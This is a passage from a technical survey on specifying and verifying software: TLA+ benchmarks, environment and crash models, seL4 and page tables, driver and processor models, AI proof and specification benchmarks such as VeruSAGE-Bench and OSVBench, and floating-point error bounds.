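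All four agents failed on seven focused tasks, all of which involved atomic operations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 later solved five of these tasks, but only one of the seven modules that had remained unsolved. The original proofs are public, so some of them may have been in the models' training data.

*SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang et al., 2025) tested whether AI models can write the specifications themselves, by asking for TLA+ specifications of 11 real systems. It checked whether each specification ran, permitted the behaviour recorded from the real code, and satisfied properties the researchers had chosen. The AI models of 2025 did well on a simple lock and badly on Etcd, a distributed database. Their specifications violated 8.3% of the safety properties but 41.9% of the liveness properties, often because fairness assumptions were missing or incorrect.

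In a 2026 article published by SIGOPS, a professional group for operating systems researchers, newer models wrote specifications with nearly perfect syntax but averaged only about 46% for matching the code and 41% for the required properties. The specifications often described the textbook protocol instead of the program. In ZooKeeper, for example, a server's new vote replaces its old one, but Claude Sonnet's specification kept both, as many textbook specifications do.

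*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports even lower scores. With the best of four prompting methods, 25 open-weight models working from English descriptions produced specifications that passed TLC in 8.6% of attempts. None passed with the other three methods, but nearly all of those failures came from faults in the test setup, such as missing files, so the study is weak evidence about what models can specify.

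Agents write much better specifications when they get better feedback. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 write TLA+ models of real code, compare them with recorded runs, and repair them. On five systems, Specula scored 100% on SysMoBench's measures, while Opus 4.8 without this process scored 81%. Across 48 systems, Specula found 249 bugs, including a deadlock at least five years old in a GCC library. When TLC searched for the shortest route to a bug, that route was often only about nine steps. A typical system took 3.7 hours and cost $57.

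Specula's results also show that requirements can be hard to state. Agents had to revise invariants for 36 of the 48 systems. One invariant, that two network gateways are never both on standby, needed four revisions to allow for all the legitimate exceptions. Only 0.9% of the invariants were liveness properties, although TLC also checked for deadlocks.

MongoDB, a widely used database, lets users choose a faster setting that confirms a write once most servers have it in memory, so the textbook rule that committed data must already be on disk does not apply. Both rules are easy to write in TLA+, and Specula found the right one in the project's revision history. A newly written database has no such history, so before a verifier can grade it, someone must decide which guarantee it should give.

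## Specifying programs that use files, networks and outside services

`Max` always returns the same answer for the same array, but a function that reads a file can return different answers for the same file name, because another program may have changed the file between calls. It may also fail because of a faulty disk or a lost connection. A function that saves a file may return nothing, because its purpose is to change something outside the program. A postcondition that covers only arguments and results can't describe such functions. Their specifications need an environment model, which sets out the assumptions about files, networks and other code outside the verified program. In IronFleet's model, for example, the network can lose or repeat any message.

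### Four ways to model the outside world

The most direct way is to treat the world as an extra argument. A function that saves `data` under `name` takes the old world `w` and returns a new one, `w'`:

```
save(w, name, data) = w'
  where  w'.files[name]  = data
  and    w'.files[other] = w.files[other]   for every other name
```

The last line is a frame condition. This makes saving an ordinary function again, which any verifier can handle. But the simple version assumes nothing else changes the files during the call, and it describes only the call's start and end. It suits a program that runs once and stops better than a server that runs for months.

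The specification of a server can instead restrict its trace, a list of everything it has sent and received so far. For an online shop, it might require every shipping order in the trace to come after a payment for the same purchase. This requirement must hold after each event, so it can apply to a server that never stops running. Ghost code can record the trace. IronFleet's rule about receiving messages before sending any is also a condition on a trace.

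A trace records one run. An interaction tree represents every possible run at once, with a branch for each answer the outside world might give. Xia, Zakowski and colleagues (2019) developed the idea for Rocq in *Interaction Trees*. A program that reads a settings file, and uses default settings if that fails, would look roughly like this:

```
Vis (read "settings")
    (answer ↦ if answer is an error
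              then Ret default
              else Ret (parse answer))
```

In an interaction tree, `Vis` marks a visible event and `Ret` ends the program with a result. The tree can be infinite, so it can represent a program that never stops. As *Choice Trees* (2022) explains, the usual comparison of two trees ignores finite runs of silent internal steps, so two programs can count as equivalent even if one takes more of these steps between events. Interaction trees are poorly suited to programs that pass functions as data, a limit that *Modular Denotational Semantics for Effects with Guarded Interaction Trees* (2023) tries to remove.

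The easiest method is to write axioms about library calls, such as a postcondition for `rename` that the verifier accepts without proof. Verus's `external_body` does this, and SWE-Proof uses axioms for functions that a task leaves unchanged. If two axioms contradict each other, the verifier will accept anything. The grader has to supply the axioms, because a model could misuse its own axioms the way it could misuse `assume`.

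### Saving a file safely

Suppose a text editor has to save a document over its previous version. If `files` maps names to contents, the ordinary specification in Dafny-like notation is:

```
method Save(name, data)
  ensures files == old(files)[name := data]
```

The right-hand side is the old map with one entry replaced, so the line also requires every other file to stay the same. A program can satisfy the specification by emptying the file and then writing the new data into it. But if the machine loses power between those two steps, the user loses both versions. The specification allows this because a postcondition applies only when the method returns, and the power failure prevents it from returning.

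Crash Hoare logic, which Chen, Ziegler and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*, fills this gap. It adds a crash condition, which describes every state in which the machine might stop, and a recovery procedure, which runs after a restart. For the editor, the extra requirement is:

```
after a crash and recovery:
  files == old(files)  ||  files == old(files)[name := data]
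```

The user gets either the old document or the new one, and never a mixture. The usual way to achieve this takes four steps:

```
1  write data to a temporary file
2  flush the temporary file to disk
3  rename the temporary file to name
4  flush the directory to disk
```

The recovery procedure deletes any temporary file it finds.

| When the power fails | What is on the disk | After recovery |
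|---|---|---|
| During step 1 or 2 | The old document and perhaps part of a temporary file | Old version |
| Between steps 2 and 3 | The old document and a complete temporary file | Old version |
| During step 3 or 4 | Either version, depending on whether the rename reached the disk | Old or new version |
| After step 4 | The new document | New version |

The crash condition C has to cover everything in the middle column. The power may also fail during recovery, so the proof has two parts:

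```
{P} save    {Q}            if it crashes: C
{C} recover {old or new}   if it crashes: C
```

Recovery must work from any state in C, and a crash during recovery must leave the disk in one of those states, so that recovery can start over as often as necessary.

The proof is reliable only if its model of the disk is accurate. Operating systems keep recent writes in memory for a while and may carry them out in a different order. Without step 2, the rename could reach the disk before the data, and the user might find an empty document after a crash. If the model assumed that writes reach the disk immediately and in order, a verifier would accept the program without step 2. Chen and colleagues' model instead allows any subset of the unfinished writes to be on the disk after a crash.

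They used this logic to build FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes. Creating a file, for example, changes both the record on disk that describes the file and the directory that lists it. FSCQ first writes both changes to a log, then adds a commit record, and only then copies the changes to their proper places. After a crash, recovery finishes the copying if it finds the commit record and discards the log otherwise, so either both changes happen or neither does.

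FSCQ has fewer features than an ordinary file system. Compiling a small operating system took 3.7 seconds on FSCQ, compared with 2.2 seconds on ext4, a standard Linux file system, in a comparable mode. FSCQ's trusted base includes the Haskell compiler and an unverified driver. Because FSCQ has no option to delay writes, the editor could skip steps 2 and 4 when running on it. Skipping them would be incorrect on many other file systems, so whether a program is correct can depend on the environment model. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that many application developers misunderstand what file systems guarantee after a crash.

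### Bugs in three verified systems

Chen and colleagues also pointed out that Verdi assumes a server's saved data survives a restart, with no proof that the code which saves it works. Two years later, this turned out to matter. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, a verified key-value store. They read the code and specifications, and ran the systems while a tool reordered and duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and caused system calls to fail. They also checked whether bugs from one system, or from similar unverified software, occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

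| Location | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glue code between the verified program and the operating system | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of Verdi's bugs involved files. One was almost the same mistake as the careless `Save`. The server emptied its old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data. In another, the server treated any failure to open its snapshot after a restart as a missing snapshot. A temporary error, such as too many open files, could therefore make it continue as though earlier operations had never happened.

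Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its glue code used UDP, a protocol that can lose or repeat packets. One lost packet could stop a server's users from ever seeing an update. The total for glue code includes one bug in code that Rocq generated from a verified function. The function called itself so many times that the server ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

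IronFleet had no bugs in its glue code, but its specification was weaker than many users would expect. Clients usually resend a request that gets no reply, so the server tracks requests to avoid carrying out the same one twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this check by changing seven lines, and the program still verified. They also proved in Dafny that the specification allows a single "add one" request to leave a counter at any value. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about this, that linearizability as they understand it does not require preventing duplicates, and that the application could remove duplicates itself. That design is reasonable, but anyone using the specification to grade bank servers would pass a server that repeats withdrawals.

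The worst tool bug was in a script that runs Dafny and reads its output. If the solver crashed, the script reported success, even for a program that asserted `false`, because it stopped reading before the error message. The solver supplied with IronFleet did crash on startup, because someone had packaged it with incompatible libraries. A grading script could easily contain the same mistake, so it should be tested on programs that ought to fail.

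The proofs did protect the parts they covered. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs and found none in the verified protocols. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper, they counted 12 protocol bugs. The two counts come from different methods, and the unverified systems are much larger, but each of the four had at least one protocol bug.

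Later work has proved properties of some glue code. One of Verdi's bugs allowed a client to hide extra commands inside a request, because the server separated commands with spaces and line breaks but didn't mark the ones that belonged to the data. In *Foundations for Formally Verified Network Protocol Parsers in Lean 4*, Porto and de Melo verify code that reads and writes messages in MQTT, a protocol common among small connected devices. They prove that reading a written message recovers the original, and that if the reader accepts some bytes as a message, the writer would produce exactly those bytes for that message. The first property would fail for Verdi's format. Neither property shows that the format follows the MQTT standard, since the reader and writer could contain the same mistake.

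### What was proved about a web application

RealWorld, a blogging site that developers have built in several languages, is a standard example of an ordinary web program. It has one test suite for its server and another that clicks through its pages in a browser. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a version written entirely in Lean, almost all of it by Claude Code. The post's main theorem is that such a version exists, but the post defines a RealWorld implementation as a program that passes both test suites, so the proof consists of running them.

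The Lean proofs cover narrower properties, many of them in the libraries. Paul Butcher wrote ten of the eleven libraries the site uses, and his *Formally verified CRUD* explains two of the theorems. The first is that escaped text never contains `<`, `>` or a double quotation mark. Escaping replaces special characters so that a browser displays a user's text instead of running it as code. The second is that if one of the libraries writes out a well-formed address pattern and reads it back, it gets the same pattern. This helps to ensure that links lead to pages the server can find.

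Butcher's *A (somewhat) formally verified implementation of Markdown* describes a library that turns lightly formatted text into web pages. Its safe mode is proven to stop anything in a document from inserting unwanted code into the page. But the evidence that the library follows the Markdown standards comes from the official test suites.

Tests also have to show that the site does its job, because a site that returned the same blank page for every request could satisfy all the library theorems above. When a user deletes a comment, the program checks the user's login and sends a query to the Postgres database. Lean can check that the query uses a comment number where one belongs, but proving that the comment is gone would require a model of Postgres and of the C code that connects to it.

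Proofs can cover more of a program's own decisions. Butcher's *A complete production webapp in Lean* describes a to-do list application that AI agents can also use. One theorem states that an agent without permission to change tasks can't reach any tool that changes anything. Another states that when the application refuses a sign-in, its message reveals nothing about who owns the email address. Both theorems establish useful security properties without a model of the database.

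### Services without a specification

Postgres has public source code, and developers can stay on one version, but many programs depend on services that have no formal description and that another company runs and can change at any time. Suppose a shop's program attaches an identifier to each payment request, and the environment model assumes that the payment company will never charge the same identifier twice. A verifier accepts a proof that customers pay only once. If the company later starts deleting identifiers after a day, a request repeated two days later will charge the customer again. The proof is still valid, but it relies on an assumption about the service that is no longer true.

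Public standards help in some cases. Hale, a Lean library, turns rules from the HTTP standard into theorems, such as the rule that every read-only type of request is also safe to repeat. But those theorems cover only the library's own list of request types, so another company's server could still delete something when it receives a read-only request.

The main way to address this difficulty is to test the model against the real service. Fonseca and colleagues did something similar with Verdi. They connected small test programs directly to its glue code, without the verified part, and checked three assumptions of the proof, including that the log survives recovery. Together with the tool that disrupted the network and disk, these tests detected every glue-code bug except the stack overflow. The same method could work for the payment company if developers sent repeated requests to its test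 system and compared the replies with the model.

Such tests can miss rare failures, some of which a developer can't trigger deliberately, such as a power loss in another company's data centre. The tests also need repeating, because the service may change and stop matching the model.

Testing a client against a simulated service can reveal mistakes in the client, but not in the description of the service that the simulation follows. In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, describes a verified lock for programs on different machines. The lock keeps its state in one of two Amazon databases, and its specification includes a description of how they should behave. The client's core does no input or output, so Aeneas can translate it into Lean for proof. Brooker then runs the whole client against a simulated database that follows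 the description, with failures and delays added.

A specification can also assume less about the outside world. Brooker's lock expires after a set time, so a program that checks it and then pauses for too long may write data after another program has taken the lock. The simplest way to use the lock therefore depends on timing. Brooker provides a "fenced" write, which the database accepts only if the writer still holds the lock. A fenced write needs no assumption about clocks, but it protects only data in the same database as the lock. A program that takes the lock and then charges a card through another company still depends on timing.

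## Specifying operating system kernels, drivers and hardware-facing code

An operating system's kernel is the part that runs with full access to the hardware. It divides memory and processor time among programs and provides the system calls they use to request its services. Most programs' environment models describe the operating system, but a kernel's has to describe the processor and the devices attached to it.

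### A page table

Programs on an ordinary computer use virtual addresses, which the processor converts into physical addresses, the real locations in memory. Two programs can therefore use the same virtual address without accessing each other's data. The processor usually converts addresses in blocks of 4,096 bytes, called pages, and the kernel controls the conversion by writing a page table in memory.

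In the specification, the page table is just a map. It takes each virtual page to a physical page and records whether the program may write there. In Dafny-like notation, the specification for adding a page is:

```
method MapPage(v, p, writable)
  requires v !in pages
  ensures  pages == old(pages)[v := (p, writable)]
```

This has the same form as the specification for saving a file. The real memory contains only numbers, however. On a 64-bit x86 processor, each table entry is a 64-bit number. Ignoring several other flags, its value is:

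```
entry = p × 4096  +  2 × writable  +  1
```

The final 1 marks the entry as present. For physical page 5 with writing allowed, the entry is 20,483.

One table with an entry for every virtual page would take up 512 gigabytes, so the processor uses a tree of small tables, usually with four levels. It splits the virtual page number into four parts. The first part selects an entry in the top table, which gives the address of a second table, and so on until an entry in the fourth table gives the physical page. If `walk` stands for this procedure, the relation between the map and the memory is:

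```
R(pages, mem):   for every virtual page v,
    walk(mem, v) == pages[v]    if v is in pages
    walk(mem, v) == fault       otherwise
```

The refinement proof must show that if R holds before a system call, it also holds between the new map and the new memory afterwards.

In addition to R, the proof needs an invariant that no two entries point to the same table. If two entries in an upper table pointed to the same lower table, R could still hold, but writing one entry in the lower table would map two virtual pages instead of one. Another invariant must keep the tables out of any page a program can write to, since a program that could edit its own table could give itself access to all of memory.

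The processor also reads the tables while the kernel is changing them. If the kernel links in a new table before clearing it, the processor may treat leftover data as valid entries. The postcondition would not catch this bug if the kernel cleared the table before returning. A safer specification requires the memory to match either the old map or the new one after every write, much like the crash condition for files.

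Finally, the processor caches recent translations in the TLB (translation lookaside buffer). When the kernel removes a page, it sets the entry to 0 and R holds immediately, but the processor may keep using the old translation until the kernel clears it from the TLB. If the kernel gives the physical page to another program before then, the old owner can read the new owner's data. A verifier whose hardware model has no TLB would accept a kernel with this bug.

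### seL4

seL4 is the standard example of a verified kernel. It is a microkernel, which leaves file systems and most device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, described what they believed was the first proof of full functional correctness for a general-purpose kernel. They used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the C code refines a detailed executable specification, which in turn refines an abstract one.

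| Part | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | About 4 person-months |
| Executable specification | 13,000 lines, translated from 5,700 lines of Haskell | About 2 person-years for the Haskell and 3 person-months for the translator |
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | About 2 person-months for the C |
| Proof | 200,000 lines, including libraries | About 20 person-years |

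About nine of the 20 person-years went into general tools and libraries, and 11 into seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues expected a similar kernel to need about six person-years. Most of the work in the first refinement step was proving invariants, and the whole project has more than 150 of them. Later changes could also take a lot of work, as when one feature that changed less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

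The abstract specification fixes details such as how programs encode the arguments of system calls, but deliberately leaves some choices open. For example, its scheduler may pick any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread, which does nothing. A kernel that always picked the idle thread would satisfy that part of the specification. The executable specification requires a particular priority-based scheduling method, so a grader would need to use it to check scheduling.

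If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, every system call returns, and no argument from a program can subvert the kernel. Student projects and work on an x86 version had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. In one case, the hardware returned 0xFF to indicate that no interrupt was waiting, but the code checked for zero.

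Later proofs cover integrity (programs can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (they can't learn it without permission). For some processors, an automatic tool also checks that the compiled machine code matches the C. The table shows the best-covered configuration for each type of processor. It combines seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with newer results from seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

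| Processor | C code meets the specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Machine code matches the C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | – |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | – | – |

seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains unproved. The proofs assume that the assembly code is correct, as are about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel. They also assume that the kernel manages the processor's caches and TLB correctly, so they would not catch the TLB bug described above. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover secrets that leak through timing.

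In the second half of 2026, seL4 17.0.0 fixed faults, several of which Anthropic had reported. According to the seL4 Foundation, the release focused on unverified configurations and code that the proofs don't cover. Some fixes affected security, so people who rely on a verified kernel still need to install updates.

Proofs like these are becoming easier to automate. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* combines fine-tuned language models with Isabelle's automation, and proves up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. People had already written the statements of those theorems.

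### Why drivers lag behind

seL4's kernel contains only one driver, for a timer, and the proof doesn't model the timer itself. Other drivers run as ordinary programs. This protects the kernel from most of their bugs but doesn't show that the drivers work.

Suppose a driver has to read sector 7 of a disk:

```
buffer_register := address of buffer
sector_register := 7
start_register  := 1
wait for the interrupt
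```

The postcondition is that the buffer contains the data from sector 7. The disk controller writes that data to the buffer through direct memory access (DMA), and none of these instructions does. Ordinary program proofs assume that memory changes only when the program changes it, which is false here.

The proof therefore needs a model of the controller. The model might include the assumptions that the controller reads its registers only after the start command, writes only to the given buffer, and finishes writing before it sends the interrupt. On some processors, the driver must also discard any cached copy of the buffer, or it may read old data.

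Most of this information comes from manuals written in prose. These manuals often include timing rules, such as a minimum wait after a reset, which ordinary preconditions and postconditions can't express because they don't refer to elapsed time. Manuals can also be wrong, so a driver proved correct against one could still fail on the real device. Chip makers publish lists of known errors, and Linux contains many workarounds, called quirks, for devices that don't behave as documented. Modelling a device is also less worthwhile than modelling a processor, since a model of one network card helps only with drivers for that card and closely related ones.

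Klein and colleagues avoided much of this by assuming very little about hardware. They assumed little more about the interrupt controller than that the kernel can block an interrupt and that blocked interrupts don't arrive. In their model, many other hardware operations may change the machine's state arbitrarily. This works well for proving that the kernel stays safe whatever a device does, but it would not work for the disk driver, because no driver can guarantee the right data from a disk that may return anything.

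DMA can also undermine the kernel's own proof. If the driver puts the wrong address in `buffer_register`, the disk may overwrite the kernel. The seL4 Foundation therefore states that drivers for devices that use DMA must be verified for the proof to apply. Many computers have an IOMMU, a unit that uses its own page tables to restrict devices to permitted memory, but none of seL4's verified configurations covers it.

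### Processor models

Processors are easier to specify because their makers already define the instructions precisely, and one model serves every program that runs on them. Arm publishes a machine-readable specification of its architecture. The official formal model of RISC-V is written in Sail, a language designed for such models. Sail's tools can turn a model into an emulator, or into definitions for a proof assistant, which people can use to prove properties of machine code, including RISC-V binaries.

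The emulator lets people test the model. Researchers have booted Linux on Sail models, and they can run the same test programs on a model and a real chip to look for differences. This doesn't help with the disk driver, though, because a model of the processor's instructions leaves out the disk controller.

A small omission in a processor model can leave a bug undetected. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. Silva and colleagues mention that CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor did not limit the width of an immediate field, which holds a constant inside an instruction. The real field has 16 bits, so it can hold only numbers from −32,768 to 32,767.

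In 2011, a team at the University of Utah found the mistake by compiling randomly generated C programs. To reserve a large block of stack memory, CompCert had produced an instruction with the constant −44,432. The proof did not rule out this instruction because the model allowed it. The assembler, which turns such instructions into machine code, rejected it. If the assembler had kept only the lowest 16 bits without reporting an error, the constant would have become 21,104, and the program would have moved its stack pointer in the wrong direction.

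### VeruSAGE-Bench

Yang and colleagues took the 849 proof tasks in VeruSAGE-Bench from eight Rust projects that experts had already verified in Verus. Each task is one function or lemma. The model receives a file with the code, the specifications and all their dependencies, and must write the missing proof.

| Source | Tasks | Average lines of specification per task |
|---|---|---|
| NRKernel, a page table | 204 | 676 |
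| Atmosphere, an operating system | 157 | 731 |
| IronKV, a key-value store | 118 | 141 |
| Anvil's library for temporal logic | 104 | 29 |
| A memory allocator | 89 | 51 |
| Anvil's controllers | 63 | 2,037 |
| Storage in persistent memory | 63 | 249 |
| A library that replicates data structures | 29 | 41 |
| Vest, a library for reading and writing binary formats | 22 | 29 |
| **All** | **849** | **498** |

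In three earlier Verus sets, the average was between 8 and 25 lines. (Tasks from the same project share many definitions, so counting each distinct line once would give a much smaller total.) Loop invariants make up less than 2% of the proofs, compared with 24% to 64% in the earlier sets, while separate lemmas are much more common.

Claude Opus 4.5, working in a general coding agent that could run Verus, proved 797 of the tasks, or 94%. Sonnet 4.5 proved 81%, and GPT-5 proved 50% in the same kind of agent. Memorization can't explain much of this, because Opus 4.5 proved 93% of the tasks from Atmosphere, which was not yet public when the experiments began. Models also finished 33 proofs that the developers of one operating system had not completed.

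The standard tasks help the model a lot by including the statements, but not the proofs, of any lemmas the experts used. Yang and colleagues removed these lemmas from the 460 tasks that had them. Opus 4.5's success rate on those tasks fell only from 92% to 87%, but the average cost rose to $52, compared with about $14 for a standard task. The success rate fell much more on Anvil's controllers, the hardest project, where Opus 4.5 proved 83% of the standard tasks but only 41% of those without lemmas, at $96 each.

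Many of the controller proofs require finding a stronger invariant than the one in the task. A condition may hold in every reachable state even though a single step, considered alone, doesn't preserve it. The solution is to add conditions until every step preserves the whole set. The models of 2025 had difficulty choosing these conditions. Current models would probably do better, but there are no published results for them on these tasks.

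Experts divided each system in VeruSAGE-Bench into functions, decided what each function should guarantee and wrote every specification before any model saw the tasks. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at this work. Some of the guarantees are deliberately narrow. In an example simplified from NRKernel, a function returns the largest physical address for a given address width, but its postcondition requires only that the result be below 2⁵², so a function that always returned 0 would satisfy it. This bound may be enough for the callers' proofs, but it would be a poor specification for grading newly written code.

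### Models that write kernel specifications

In *OSVBench*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked models to write the specifications instead. Their 245 tasks come from 49 system calls of Hyperkernel, a small kernel verified with the solver Z3. The model receives an English description of a call, its C code (often with bugs added), five worked examples, and the definitions it may use. It must write the conditions under which the call succeeds and the changes the call then makes to the kernel's state. A higher-level specification stays fixed and requires, for example, that a process's recorded number of children equal the number of processes that name it as their parent.

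Li and colleagues run the verifier on many versions of the kernel, some correct and some with bugs, using the model's specification and then the experts'. The model passes if the two verdicts agree for every version. This is a strong test, but it can miss a mistake in the model's specification that none of the chosen bugs exposes.

The best of the first 12 models scored 55.1%. *BODHI* (Chang and Li, 2026) later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 74.7% with the original prompt and 96.7% with a 519-line guide to translating Hyperkernel's C code into specifications. The higher score is weak evidence of how the model would do on a new kernel, because Chang and Li wrote the guide after studying the experts' specifications for all 49 calls. They argue that the guide contains only general rules, but it has a section on message-passing calls, and three of those calls went from passing in none of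 five attempts to passing in all five.

One of their explanations for this improvement is also mistaken. A process waiting for a message can name the only sender it will accept, or store 0 to accept anyone. The two versions of the check are:

```
rejected:   ipc_from == 0  or  ipc_from == current
corrected:  ipc_from != 0  implies  ipc_from == current
```

Chang and Li say that the first version allows invalid states, but the two versions are logically equivalent. The guide helped, so the original specification must have failed for another reason.

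Without the guide, Opus 4.6 scored 79.6% when the C code was correct and 61% to 72%, depending on the type of bug, when a bug had been added. It may sometimes have copied the bug into the specification. A grader that used such a specification would accept the buggy code.

### Specifications without proofs

Some newer systems use detailed specifications without machine-checked proof. *OSFOUNDRY* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an operating system in about 8,000 lines of structured specification. The specification covers what each module does, what it assumes about other modules and guarantees to them, and how it uses locks. AI agents write the code from the specification, then build, run, test and review it. The resulting system boots and passes all 70 of its functional tests. The team later added a graphical interface by changing the specification and having agents update the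 code.

In a further test on 11 Linux bug fixes, the method was 1.8 times as accurate as the coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5. With so few tasks, the difference could be as small as nine successes against five. The tests and reviews can catch many mistakes, but a rare error in how two threads share memory could easily pass both.

*FM-AGENT* (Ding, Wang and Chen, 2026) applies Hoare's method to large programs by writing the preconditions and postconditions in English. A language model works out what each function should do, mainly from the code that calls it. It then follows the function's code step by step and checks whether the result meets the postcondition.

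Deriving a function's specification from its callers helps to avoid copying the function's bugs into the specification. For example, an AI-written C compiler had a function that recognises the language's keywords, but it rejected `nullptr` because it first checked the word's opening letter against an incomplete list. A specification derived from the function itself included the incomplete list, but one derived from its callers required the function to recognise every keyword, which exposed the bug.

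FM-Agent reports a bug only after generating a test that triggers it. It found 522 new bugs in AI-written systems of up to 143,000 lines, taking at most two days per system. It is useful for finding bugs, but finding none is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof, since the model can make mistakes in both the specification and the reasoning. It also handles only sequential code, so it can't check how a kernel's threads interact.

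## Specifying floating-point and numerical code

Computers store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. The usual 64-bit version, double precision, keeps 53 significant binary digits. The IEEE 754 standard defines exactly what a single addition or multiplication must return, so the basic operations are easy to specify. Programs built from these operations are harder to specify because their results are rarely the exact answers people have in mind.

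### Rounding

A double can't hold 0.1 exactly, because 1/10 never ends in binary, just as 1/3 never ends in decimal. The nearest doubles to 0.1 and 0.2 are both slightly too large. The exact sum of these stored values falls halfway between two neighbouring doubles:

```
nearest double to 0.3          0.29999999999999998890…
exact sum of stored values     0.30000000000000001665…
next double up                 0.30000000000000004441…
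```

IEEE 754 normally rounds a tie to the number whose last binary digit is 0, which here is the upper one. The program therefore gets a result slightly above the value it stores for 0.3.

Suppose the postcondition is `result == a + b`. If `+` means exact addition, no program that returns a double can satisfy this for 0.1 and 0.2, so the specification is infeasible. If `+` means floating-point addition, the postcondition is true but only repeats the code.

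Even a postcondition that compares floating-point results with `==` needs care. Dividing 0 by 0 gives NaN ("not a number"), which IEEE 754 treats as unequal to itself, so the postcondition fails whenever NaN is the right result. The standard also treats 0 and −0 as equal, although 1/0 is infinity and 1/−0 is minus infinity.

### What to require instead

Authors have several options. For a function that returns r as the square root of a positive number x, they might be:

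| Kind of specification | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Bit-for-bit | r is the double nearest to √x |
| Forward error | r differs from √x by at most one part in 10¹⁵ |
| Backward error | r is the exact square root of a number within one part in 10¹⁵ of x |
| Property | A larger x never gives a smaller r (monotonicity) |

Bit-for-bit specifications suit single operations and short library functions. In longer programs, they fix details the user may not care about. For example, many processors have a fused multiply-add, which computes ax + b and rounds once instead of twice. *FloatLib* (George, Adkisson and Anandkumar, 2026) gives an example in a 24-bit format where the fused operation returns −2⁻¹⁸ and the separate operations return 0. IEEE 754 recommends but doesn't require correct rounding for functions such as exponentials and sines, so two libraries that follow the standard can return different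 bits.

Backward error measures how much the input would have to change for the program's output to be exactly right. If a program returns 1.4142 for √2, it has found the exact square root of 1.99996164, which is within 0.002% of the input. If the input came from a measurement with an error of 1%, a more accurate root would be of little use. Some problems greatly magnify small changes in their inputs, so a program with a tiny backward error can have a large forward error. Grading by backward error avoids penalizing the program for this magnification, which it can't control.

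Properties such as monotonicity are easier to state but leave much more open. A function that always returns 0 is monotonic.

### Adding n numbers

The simplest way to add a list of numbers is:

```
s := x[1]
for i := 2 to n:   s := s + x[i]
```

Each addition returns (1 + δ) times the exact sum of its two inputs, where |δ| ≤ u = 2⁻⁵³. George and colleagues proved the corresponding rounding bound in Lean for any format of this type, except near zero, where a relative bound can fail. The bound still holds for addition there, because such small sums are exact.

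The first two numbers pass through all n − 1 additions and later numbers pass through fewer. Collecting these factors gives the standard bound:

```
computed sum  =  x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + xₙ(1 + θₙ),    each |θᵢ| ≤ γ

|computed sum − exact sum|  ≤  γ · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where  γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)
```

The top line bounds the backward error, so the computed result is the exact sum of numbers close to the inputs. The forward bound follows from it. Both bounds assume rounding to nearest, finite inputs, no overflow and (n − 1)u below 1. A precondition can rule out overflow by requiring the inputs' absolute values to add up to no more than half the largest double.

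For n = 1,000 in double precision, γ is 999 × 2⁻⁵³, or about 1.11 × 10⁻¹³. If a thousand positive numbers add up to a million, the error is at most about 0.00000011.

The same bound holds for every order of addition, because no number can pass through more than n − 1 additions. Suppose one number is 1 and the other 999 are all 2⁻⁵³. If the program starts with the 1, each addition lands exactly halfway between 1 and the next double and rounds back to 1, so the final result is 1. If it adds the small numbers first, their sum is exact, and the final result is about 1 + 1.11 × 10⁻¹³. These results are 500 doubles apart, so a bit-for-bit specification based on one order rejects the result of the other. Both results meet the error bound, although the first only just does.

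The bound is much less useful when large numbers cancel. Adding 10¹⁶, 1 and −10¹⁶ from left to right gives 0, although the exact answer is 1. The bound allows an error of about 4.4, so a program could return 5 and pass. The result 0 still has a tiny backward error, because it would be the exact sum if the last number changed by one part in 10¹⁶. An author who needs the exact answer rounded once would have to specify that, and the simple left-to-right loop would fail.

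### Tools for rounding errors

Flocq, a Rocq library by Sylvie Boldo and Guillaume Melquiond, supplies the theory behind much of this work. According to George and colleagues, Flocq represents a format as a grid of numbers whose spacing depends on their size. One set of theorems can therefore cover double precision, fixed-point numbers and many other formats.

Gappa, by Marc Daumas and Melquiond, bounds the error of a whole expression and produces a proof that Rocq can check. It combines the ranges of values with bounds on each rounding error. For example, suppose a program computes x·x + x for x between 1 and 2. The product is at most 4, so rounding it adds an error of at most 2⁻⁵². The sum is at most 6, so rounding it adds at most 2⁻⁵¹. The total error is therefore at most 3 × 2⁻⁵², or about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶.

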